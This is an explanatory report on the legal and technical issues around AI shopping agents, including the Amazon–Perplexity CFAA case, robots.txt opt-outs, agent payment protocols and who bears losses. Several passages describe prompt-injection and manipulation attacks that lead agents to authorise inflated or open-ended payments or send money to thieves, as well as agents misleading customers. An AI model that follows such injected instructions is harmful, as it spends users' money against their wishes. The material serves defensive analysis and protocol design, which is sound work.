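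On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a trial can settle the case. She had indicated that the decision was close. Following *Power Ventures*, she reasoned that the Assistant had permission from customers but not from Amazon to enter the customers' accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it during the appeal.

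The appeal judges struggled to find a suitable comparison. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. That comparison would have made the case much like the bank example. But on 4 August, Tung and the two other judges cancelled the injunction.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the August decision stands.

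The lawsuit continues in the lower court. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. The August decision depends on what those servers do and do not connect to.

### Why the judges said the customer accesses Amazon

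Suppose a customer tells the Assistant to find a grinder on Amazon. Comet, running on the customer's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction, such as which button to click. Comet follows it, and the customer's computer sends the next request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers exchange data with the customer's computer but never directly with Amazon's servers.

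Smith took the clearest account of this process from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others. The brief supported Perplexity's argument that it had never entered an Amazon computer.

The judges started from *Van Buren*, which treats "access" as entering a computer system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and the word covers people and companies but not software. The Assistant is therefore a tool, and the judges concluded that the customer was using it to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but that alone did not amount to entry.

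*Power Ventures* did not settle the point because the judges assumed that Power had accessed Facebook and discussed only whether it had permission. The August decision rested on access alone, so the judges did not need to decide whether Amazon's objections had removed Perplexity's permission or what counts as a loss.

They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon were a crime, customers who asked it to shop there might be guilty of helping. Smith doubted that Congress had meant to expose them to prosecution for using an AI browser.

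Calling the Assistant a tool leaves open whether it is the customer's or Perplexity's. Amazon had a serious argument that it was Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers choose the steps and the customer may not look at any of them. Someone who tells a customer over the phone where to click would not normally be entering Amazon's computers, which supports the ruling. But the customer on the phone can decide whether to follow each instruction, while Comet carries them out automatically. Smith left room for Amazon's argument by declining to say whether an operator with more control over its agent might be entering a website's computers through it.

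The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak as well. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but it was unclear how much customers would blame Amazon for the choices of an agent they had decided to use. Amazon's security expert could not fully reproduce all the risks, according to Perplexity, and only one of the examples involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon's. *BrowseSafe++* found in tests that prompt injection is a real danger for browser agents in general, but an injunction required better evidence about this agent and this store.

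### Should a shop have the right to refuse an agent?

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's or an airline's decision not to take part. Its demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, and Google and Anthropic already name some of their agents. But a name would also let Amazon block the agent, so Perplexity had a strong reason not to provide one.

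The comparison with delivery apps is imperfect because a delivery app lists a restaurant's food in its own marketplace, where it can affect the restaurant's prices and reputation. The Assistant shops in the customer's own Amazon account, as a relative might for someone who finds the website difficult. Perplexity preferred a comparison with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. This understates what the Assistant does, because Safari doesn't choose the product.

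The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported Perplexity in a joint filing, ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), because they were concerned about journalists and researchers who study online platforms. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, this work uses automated tools that often depend on volunteers giving access to their accounts. If a platform's objection made such access a crime, a social network could stop an investigation into its own conduct by sending a letter of objection.

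This argument is strong against using the CFAA, because "access" must mean the same thing for a shopping agent as for a journalist's tool. It is weaker support for requiring shops to admit agents, because a narrower law could protect research and still let a shop turn away an agent that spends money. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, supported Amazon, so groups concerned with journalism were on both sides.

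Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sees no easy answer. Site owners need a legal right to keep out attackers, but Goldman expects them to claim broader rights than they need. If every site could set conditions backed by serious penalties, people would have to check each site's rules before letting software help them.

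### Applying the ruling to other agents

The decision concerns one product and a preliminary injunction, and courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow it. The table shows how its reasoning might apply if a customer sent an agent into their account at a shop that had told the agent's operator to stay away.

| Agent | Whose computer contacts the shop? | CFAA claim against the operator |
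|---|---|---|
| Runs on the customer's computer and follows a specific request | The customer's | Unlikely to succeed |
| Runs on the operator's servers | The operator's | Much stronger |
| Acts with little direction | Either | Uncertain |

An agent on the customer's computer is closest to Comet. The operator's legal position would be even stronger if the model also ran there, because the operator would then send no instructions during the purchase. Evading a block might not change the result. In *Power Ventures*, carrying on after a block helped show that Power had no permission, but permission is irrelevant if the operator never accesses the shop's website.

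With a hosted agent, the operator's own computers open the shop's pages, sign in and send the order. That is much closer to what Power did, and *Power Ventures* is still binding in the Ninth Circuit. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that an agent carries more risk if it does not use the customer's computer as a relay.

The operator could still argue that the customer is the one acting. Goldman points to the Cablevision case, in which the court held that customers made the copies of television programmes stored on the company's equipment, because they pressed the button to record. But that was a copyright case, so it helps an operator less than *Power Ventures* helps a shop.

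The ruling gives operators a reason to choose the design that shops find harder to recognise. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises them to avoid connecting their own computers directly to the sites their agents use. If operators follow the advice, more agents will run on customers' computers. That would lower the operator's legal risk, but the agent could do just as much damage with a payment card.

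Agents that act with little direction are the hardest to fit into the ruling. Suppose a customer tells an agent to replace kitchen equipment whenever something breaks. Three months later, it orders a grinder from a shop the customer has never heard of. Software isn't a person, however independently it acts, so a court would have to attribute the access to the shop's computers either to the customer, who did not choose the shop, or to the operator, who did not know about the purchase.

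The CFAA also requires the access to be intentional. At the June hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. If it does not, and neither the customer nor the operator intended to enter a shop's computers, the shop may have no one to sue under the CFAA. A court might avoid this result by finding that the operator intended its agent to enter whichever shops it chose. The August decision does not rule this out, because Smith described an Assistant that relied on the user's direction and limited the holding to the case's facts.

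### Contracts and other claims

A website's terms of service can forbid agents even where the CFAA does not. Smith notes that the decision leaves Amazon free to regulate access to its store through its terms for users. Amazon had already begun to rely on those terms in September, when it blocked Meta's Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

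A website can win a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. After hiQ won its appeal on the CFAA, a lower court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban (Ropes & Gray, 2026). LinkedIn could enforce the agreement directly against hiQ because hiQ had accepted it.

A shopping agent's operator may never have accepted a shop's terms, but the customer has, so the simplest claim is against the customer. Few shops will want to sue a customer over a purchase, and they would struggle to show what they lost by the sale. A shop can instead close the customer's account, which blocks the agent but also loses the customer. Both options require the shop to know that an agent placed the order, and a contract does not help it find out.

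A shop could argue that an agent's operator is liable for persuading customers to break their agreements with the shop. Amazon would have a stronger case than most, because it had repeatedly told Perplexity that its agent was unwelcome. Ropes & Gray also mention unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property without taking it. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court required actual harm to the computer system for such a trespass claim. A crawler that slows down a server might meet that test, but an agent that opens a dozen pages almost certainly would not.

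Goldman recalls an older dispute that may help Amazon. In 2007, Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software let ticket brokers buy scarce tickets quickly. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG kept helping, for example by sending their requests through many of its own IP addresses. An operator could therefore be liable for its agent even if its customers are the ones who access the site.

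The August decision creates some risk for those customers. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon could in principle accuse them, rather than Perplexity, of doing so without permission. *Van Buren* probably protects customers who use an agent in their own account, since they are entitled to enter it. The risk would be greater for someone who sent an agent in through another person's account after Amazon had closed their own. Smith did not decide what claims Amazon might have against customers, or whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. Who pays when an agent makes a mistaken purchase is a separate question.

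### The legal force of robots.txt

For crawlers, the legal argument is usually about copying. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means automated analysis. Rights holders can opt out, except where research organisations and cultural institutions are mining for scientific research. For material published online, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of an appropriate way to opt out.

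A line in robots.txt can therefore have legal consequences in Europe. If a newspaper validly uses one to reserve the right to mine its articles, the exception no longer covers a company that copies them for commercial AI training, and the company may be infringing copyright. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting such opt-outs.

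The code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt and to respecting other suitable machine-readable signals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show how it does so.

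Courts are still deciding which opt-outs count. In 2021, the nonprofit LAION copied a photograph from a picture agency whose terms barred automated programs, and the photographer sued. An appeal court in Hamburg ruled for LAION in December 2025. It held, among other things, that the ban was not machine-readable by 2021 standards because it was an ordinary sentence in the agency's terms. A robots.txt rule is safer for the owner because crawlers have been able to read such rules since 1994.

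In the United States, publishers have tried to give robots.txt legal force through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and IGN, argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring its robots.txt files. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. A crawler can ignore the file without breaking or bypassing anything, because the server sends the page anyway.

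A court in Pennsylvania had taken a different view in 2007, in *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding*. The judge accepted that a site's robots.txt file could act as an access control in that case because, unusually, the Internet Archive's own software checked the file and withheld archived pages if the site's owner had disallowed them. The claim still failed, since the archive's system had malfunctioned and the law firm that viewed the pages had not bypassed it.

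Even a real technical barrier may not qualify. Google accused the scraping company SerpApi of bypassing a system that protects its search results. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, a judge dismissed the complaint because Google had not plausibly alleged that the system operated with the authority of the content's copyright owners. The grinder shop could meet the same objection if its product photographs belong to the manufacturer.

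In August 2025 Amazon also extended its robots.txt restrictions to bots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and to Google's Project Mariner, a browser agent, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. The August 2026 decision did not depend on the file. The European opt-out would not have helped Amazon much either, because copyright law does not let a shop control who places an order.

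## What controls suit an agent that spends money, and who pays when it errs?

The main controls on an agent that spends a customer's money are narrow permissions, spending caps, lists of approved sellers and confirmation before payment. They work best when software outside the language model enforces them, because the model may misread a request or follow a hidden instruction. If the agent makes a bad purchase within its limits, the user usually bears the loss under current rules, unless the seller has to accept a return.

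### Limiting what the agent can do

A user can give an agent a delegated credential instead of a password. The user signs in at the bank or shop and chooses what the agent may do, and the bank or shop issues a token, a code that stands for that permission. The agent presents the token with each request, and the bank or shop refuses any request the permission doesn't cover. An agent with a token for a single $90 order can't view old orders or pay for a second order. The token protects much less if the bank or shop offers only full access or none, and it doesn't restrict an agent in a browser where the user has already signed in.

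A spending cap limits the loss whatever the cause, whether the agent misunderstood the user or an attacker took control of it. But an agent with a cap of $90 per payment can still spend $900 in ten payments. Preventing this requires a cap on total spending and one party that counts every payment. Neither cap stops an agent from overpaying within the limit, as some buyers did in the negotiation experiments.

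Lists of approved sellers keep money away from fake shops and thieves' bank accounts. They are less useful for marketplaces, where one approved name may cover thousands of sellers. An attacker might also get an agent to buy gift cards from an approved shop and send the codes to a stranger.

Asking the user to confirm a payment can catch a wrong size or colour, because the user knows what they wanted. But someone who has approved twenty harmless payments will probably approve the next one without reading the prompt, so an agent should ask rarely, for example before a large payment or a first order from a new seller. The prompt should show the goods, the seller, the delivery address and the final price. Ordinary software should take these details from the order itself, since a manipulated model could describe a $500 order as a $50 one.

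A purchase log helps users notice repeated errors sooner and gives them evidence for a refund, though it doesn't directly prevent errors. Rao and AssembleDebug (2026) report in *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* that in November 2026 Google began adding a page to Google Wallet where people can view and manage purchases made through its Gemini assistant. A log drawn from payment records is more reliable than the agent's own report of what it bought, which may repeat its mistake.

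Cancellation periods let the user undo a bad order. Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery, and since June 2026 EU sellers have had to offer an online cancellation function. The right does not cover custom-made goods, or hotel rooms and concert tickets for a fixed date, and the buyer often must pay return postage. US federal law has no general equivalent for online orders. An agent could also wait an hour before paying to give its user time to object, but scarce tickets may sell out first.

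### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Shops and banks can enforce a user's limits only if they know them. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give them this information in a form they can check. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

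Version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order.
- The merchant supplies the goods.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies a way to pay.
- The merchant's payment processor handles the charge.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user approves a mandate.

Any role except the trusted surface may use a language model, but deterministic code must still do the checks.

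A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Either can be open, setting limits for a future order, or closed, approving one particular order. PayPal describes an older version with Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates.

If the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

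1. The agent assembles a basket, and the merchant signs it.
2. The trusted surface shows the user the order and the payment.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs a closed mandate of each type.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against its basket and requests payment.
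6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order, and the merchant and processor issue signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same hash of the signed basket. If someone changes the basket or attaches the payment to another order, the hashes no longer match and the check fails.

Version 0.2 also lets an agent buy while the user is away. Google's example is buying limited tickets as soon as they go on sale. The user signs open mandates in advance, which contain the limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the credential provider then check the order against the limits. A merchant that is unsure can send the order back to the user for approval.

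### Example: running shoes for up to $120

Suppose a customer who wears size 9 asks an agent for running shoes, for up to $120, from either of two shops, by Friday. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits on payments, and the Checkout Mandate has its own limits on merchants and goods. In simplified form, the customer's open mandates would contain:

```
Payment Mandate
  amount_range       at most 12000 cents, USD
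  allowed_payees     Shop A, Shop B
  execution_date     no later than Friday, 23:59

Checkout Mandate
  allowed_merchants  Shop A, Shop B
  line_items         one pair from a list of acceptable shoes
```

AP2 has no standard limit for a category such as "running shoes", so the agent has to list the products. The customer forgot to mention a size, and the agent listed several models in every size. On Wednesday the agent tries three purchases.

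| Order | Amount | Shop | Goods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A: $115 shoes and $19 socks, $134 in total | Too high | Allowed | Socks not allowed | Refused |
| Shop C: $110 shoes | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Shop A: $115 shoes in size 8 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Paid |

The credential provider should refuse the first order because the total is over $120. The shop should refuse it as well, because every item in the basket has to match an entry in the mandate. For the same reason, the shop should refuse an order that adds $4 socks to the $115 pair, even though the total would be only $119. The limit applies to the final payment, so $8 for delivery would also take the $115 pair over it.

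Shop C and the credential provider should both refuse the order. A dishonest shop could skip its check, but it gets no payment token unless the credential provider also fails to check.

The size 8 shoes pass every check but don't fit. The mandate proves that the customer permitted the purchase, but it isn't evidence that the agent chose well. The customer could have prevented this mistake by specifying the size in the mandate, since the product code in AP2's example includes a women's size 9. But a more precise mandate would still let the agent buy shoes that wear out in a month, or pay $115 at Shop A when Shop B sells the same pair for $95. Asking the customer to confirm the final order might catch these mistakes, but the customer would have to be available.

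The $120 limit doesn't necessarily cap total spending either. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse the open mandate unless it has received a rejection. If a compromised agent breaks this rule, AP2 allows but does not require the credential provider, the network or the processor to refuse overlapping orders. If none of them does, the agent could buy a pair from each shop.

AP2 defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, so a company could mistake the unit for dollars. If its software read a limit of 12000 cents ($120) as dollars, it would accept shoes for $12,000.

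### Attacks on mandates

Valid signatures do not prove that the user understood or wanted what they signed. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed version 0.2 of AP2 and listed 48 threats, rating eight of them high in at least one type of system. They assumed no extra defences were in place. They found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they attacked their own test system.

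In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. One of the agent's models compares each proposed mandate with the user's request, but a software update has weakened its instructions, so it now accepts a higher limit if there seems to be a good reason. A dishonest seller provides a reason by saying that a $50 purchase may need an $80 authorisation and that the recipient will be chosen at checkout. The agent drafts a mandate for up to $80 that names no recipient. The screen presents this as room for checkout costs, and the user approves it. The seller then charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid.

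Aviv and colleagues recommend a fixed rule, outside the model, that rejects any maximum above the user's limit. The screen should also show the exact maximum and warn the user if the mandate allows payment to anyone. The rule needs a record of the $50 limit that the model can't change. If the model interprets a vague request and enters the limit, the software has nothing reliable to check the maximum against.

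An earlier attack study, *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), found the same weakness in version 0.1, which protected the transaction but not the decisions that led to it.

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities found in a search for ordinary programming errors in the sample code for version 0.2. One was a timing flaw in how the code redeems payment tokens. In flaws of this type, two requests can arrive so close together that both pass the check before the system records the first. The researchers confirmed another flaw on a running merchant server, which answered a client that had not proved its identity, and they demonstrated the rest in the code. They attributed three vulnerabilities to the specification, including unenforced limits on who may receive a payment. AP2's documentation does require the recipient to be on the approved list, so a company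 that copies the sample code may omit a required check. Sample code is meant for developers to learn from, and a finished product may not have these flaws.

### OpenAI and Stripe's limited payment tokens

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, limits the payment token instead of recording everything the user authorised. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer saves a card in ChatGPT. At checkout, OpenAI sends the shop's payment company the card details and an "allowance", which sets the token's limits. The payment company returns a single-use token. OpenAI passes the token to the shop, which charges it.

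In the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, a payment token's allowance specifies a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. A thief who stole a token issued for a pair of shoes could not use it at another shop or for a larger payment. But if the agent put the wrong size in the basket, the payment would still go through. These limits protect the payment only after the agent has chosen, so the user still has to check the order.

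The protocol also reduces the risk from repeated requests. When a company requests a token from Adyen, a payment company, it attaches a key to the request. If the connection drops and the company resends the request with the same key, Adyen returns its original response. This prevents one interrupted request from producing two tokens, but it would not stop an agent that decides to place a second order.

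### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's protocol helps a shop decide whether to deal with an agent. Visa first vets the agent and gives it a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the agent then signs its requests and the shop checks the signature, much as in Web Bot Auth. The agent can also send payment information and data that helps the shop recognise an existing customer.

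Visa's approval makes a fraudulent agent less likely, but an honest agent can still choose the wrong product. An approved agent could sign all three shoe orders. The shop or the bank could refuse the first two only if it knew the customer's limits.

### Which protocols are in use?

| Protocol | What it can prove or limit | Known use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | What the user permitted, and what the agent ordered | No complete public deployment found by August |
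| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Amount, merchant, checkout session and expiry of one payment | Support from Stripe, Adyen, Checkout.com and Worldpay |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | That the agent's key belongs to an agent Visa has approved | Visa's programme for approved agents |

The payment companies' support for the Agentic Commerce Protocol does not show how many shops accept its tokens, and that support can be partial. Checkout.com's technical page *Agentic Commerce Protocol* tells AI platforms to contact the company before using the service. Worldpay's *ACP delegate token* limits the tokens to card payments by customers who don't sign in to the shop.

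Few shops seem ready for Google's approach. AP2 works alongside the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which lets agents find products and fill a basket. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reported that only 26 sites had adopted UCP by September. Google's agent was already making purchases in November. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that US users can pay by card through Visa and Mastercard tokens, and Newsroom America mentions spending caps. Neither report establishes whether these payments also use AP2 mandates.

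PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one. The protocols do different jobs, so a shop could use Visa's to identify an agent and AP2 to check what its user allowed. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. The alliance is using AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework as a basis for specifications for agent purchases. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group responsible, and members from OpenAI and Amazon help lead a related group on authentication.

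### Who bears the loss?

Payment law protects people mainly against *unauthorised* payments. Its rules were written for payments made by a thief, a relative or an employee, so applying them to software involves some guesswork. The table shows who would probably bear the loss.

| What went wrong | US credit card | US bank transfer | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used stolen payment details | The bank, except for up to $50 | The bank, except for up to $50 if the user reports the theft promptly | The bank, except for up to €50 or £35, unless the user was grossly negligent |
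| The agent broke a limit the bank didn't know about | Probably the user | The user | Unclear |
| The agent chose the wrong size within its limits | The user, unless the shop accepts returns | The user, unless the shop accepts returns | The user can usually cancel |
| The shop sent the wrong item | The shop | The shop, but the user may have to pursue it | The shop |

#### US card payments

Under the Truth in Lending Act, credit card use is unauthorised if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority means the cardholder's conduct made the user seem entitled to use the card. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama court held that the Act's $50 cap on liability for unauthorised use did not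 apply, because the cardholder had let the associate use the card.

An agent that spends $300 after its user typed "no more than $120" is in much the same position as the associate. The user could argue that nobody can lend a card to software because it is not a person, but a court might then treat the purchase as the user's own act. A limit built into the payment token is safer than one typed into a chat, because the payment company can refuse a charge that exceeds it.

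Visa and Mastercard promise cardholders zero liability only for unauthorised payments. Cardholders can also dispute a charge if goods never arrive or are not what the shop agreed to deliver. The size 8 shoes wouldn't qualify, because the shop sent what the agent ordered.

#### US bank transfers and shared passwords

Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, is stricter about access that consumers share willingly. A transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave the card, code or password to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, if a consumer lets a relative make transfers and the relative transfers more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the relative no longer has permission.

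A bank could apply the same reasoning to a user who gave an agent their password. The user's best protection after a mistaken transfer is to tell the bank immediately, since later transfers by the agent should then count as unauthorised. Changing the password would also help stop them.

Prompt injection makes it harder to decide who pays. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page causes the agent to send $2,000 to a thief. The user can argue that the thief initiated the transfer and never had permission. The bank can reply that the transfer came from an agent that the user had willingly given the password to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, has said that a person tricked into revealing a password has not "furnished" it to the fraudster. But here the user chose to share the password with the agent, and the thief tricked the agent afterwards. The user's case would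 be stronger with a delegated credential that allowed payments only to named shops, because the bank would have known that the transfer was outside the permission.

#### US contracts made by software

A user usually can't get out of a purchase just because software made it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed what they did. The law dates from 1999, when the typical electronic agent was an automated ordering system. A federal law, the E-SIGN Act, also recognises such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

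The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people cancel some mistaken transactions. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's automated order page can cancel if the page gave no chance to correct the error, provided they tell the shop promptly, return the goods and have not benefited from them. This rule covers an individual's error in dealing with another party's software, so it does not clearly help when the user's own agent makes the error. It also gives no right to cancel if the shop showed a final confirmation page, even if the agent clicked straight through it.

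Another rule in the same law could give mandates some legal force. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can cancel a mistake the procedure would have caught. A shop that agreed to check mandates but accepted the $134 order without checking might therefore have to undo the sale. The size 8 order would stand, because the check would not have caught that mistake.

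The user may also have a claim against the agent's operator, for example, if the operator advertised a spending cap that didn't work. Operators' terms often limit such claims, and few people would sue over a $115 pair of shoes.

#### EU and UK rules

In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. A bank can't prove consent merely by showing that someone used the correct login. It generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. But users who fail to protect their login details, deliberately or through gross negligence, can lose the whole amount. A bank might argue that giving an agent a password is such a failure. Licensed payment initiation services are a safer option because they can legally start a payment with the customer's consent.

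Most online payments require strong authentication, such as a fingerprint plus possession of the user's phone, and the authentication is tied to a specific amount and recipient. This works well when the user approves the final basket. An agent that buys later, when the price or the shop may have changed, needs an exemption or a prior arrangement with the seller.

Under European law, users can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the payment went through the seller, they hadn't approved an exact amount, and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. Someone who signed a mandate for up to $120 would struggle to show that a $115 charge was unexpected.

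Since October 2024, UK payment companies have had to refund most victims of bank transfer scams, up to £85,000. The scheme covers customers whom a fraudster deceives into paying, so it is unclear whether it also covers payments that a deceived agent makes without the customer's involvement. UK credit card companies also share a shop's liability for breach of contract on items that cost more than £100 and up to £30,000. A customer can therefore claim from the card company if the shop sends faulty shoes, but not if the agent orders the wrong pair.

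UK regulators have begun to address agents directly. In January 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of how AI, including systems that act for consumers, could change retail finance. In March, the Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do, as they are for their employees. That guidance covers a shop whose sales agent misleads a customer, but it doesn't establish who pays when the customer's own agent makes a mistake.

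#### Merchants, card networks and consumer groups

Card network rules usually make the shop bear the loss from a fraudulent online payment. The loss normally moves to the buyer's bank if the bank checked the buyer through 3-D Secure, for example with a code or a fingerprint. Worldpay does not offer 3-D Secure with its Agentic Commerce Protocol tokens, so shops that accept these tokens through Worldpay probably still bear fraud losses. OpenAI states that it is not the merchant of record, the company legally responsible for the sale, so a customer who wants a refund for something bought in ChatGPT has to ask the shop.

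Merchants have good reason to want mandates, because customers sometimes deny purchases that they or their agents made. AP2 gives the merchant a signed Checkout Mandate to use as evidence in such disputes. The same evidence could count against the camera buyer, who signed a mandate for up to $80 after the seller had manipulated the agent. AP2 does not specify how disputes should be resolved, and for card payments that will depend largely on the card networks' rules. Mandates would be fairer evidence if they also recorded the user's original request, although merchants and banks would then learn more about their customers.

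Consumer groups want stronger duties towards users. The National Consumer Law Center has long urged Congress to extend the protections for bank transfers to people whom scammers trick into paying. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, is working with Stanford University on "loyal agents", which would have to put the user's interests ahead of those of sellers and the agent's operator. Such a duty could help a user whose agent chose a worse product because a seller had paid its operator, but an honest mistake, such as ordering the wrong shoe size, would not breach it.
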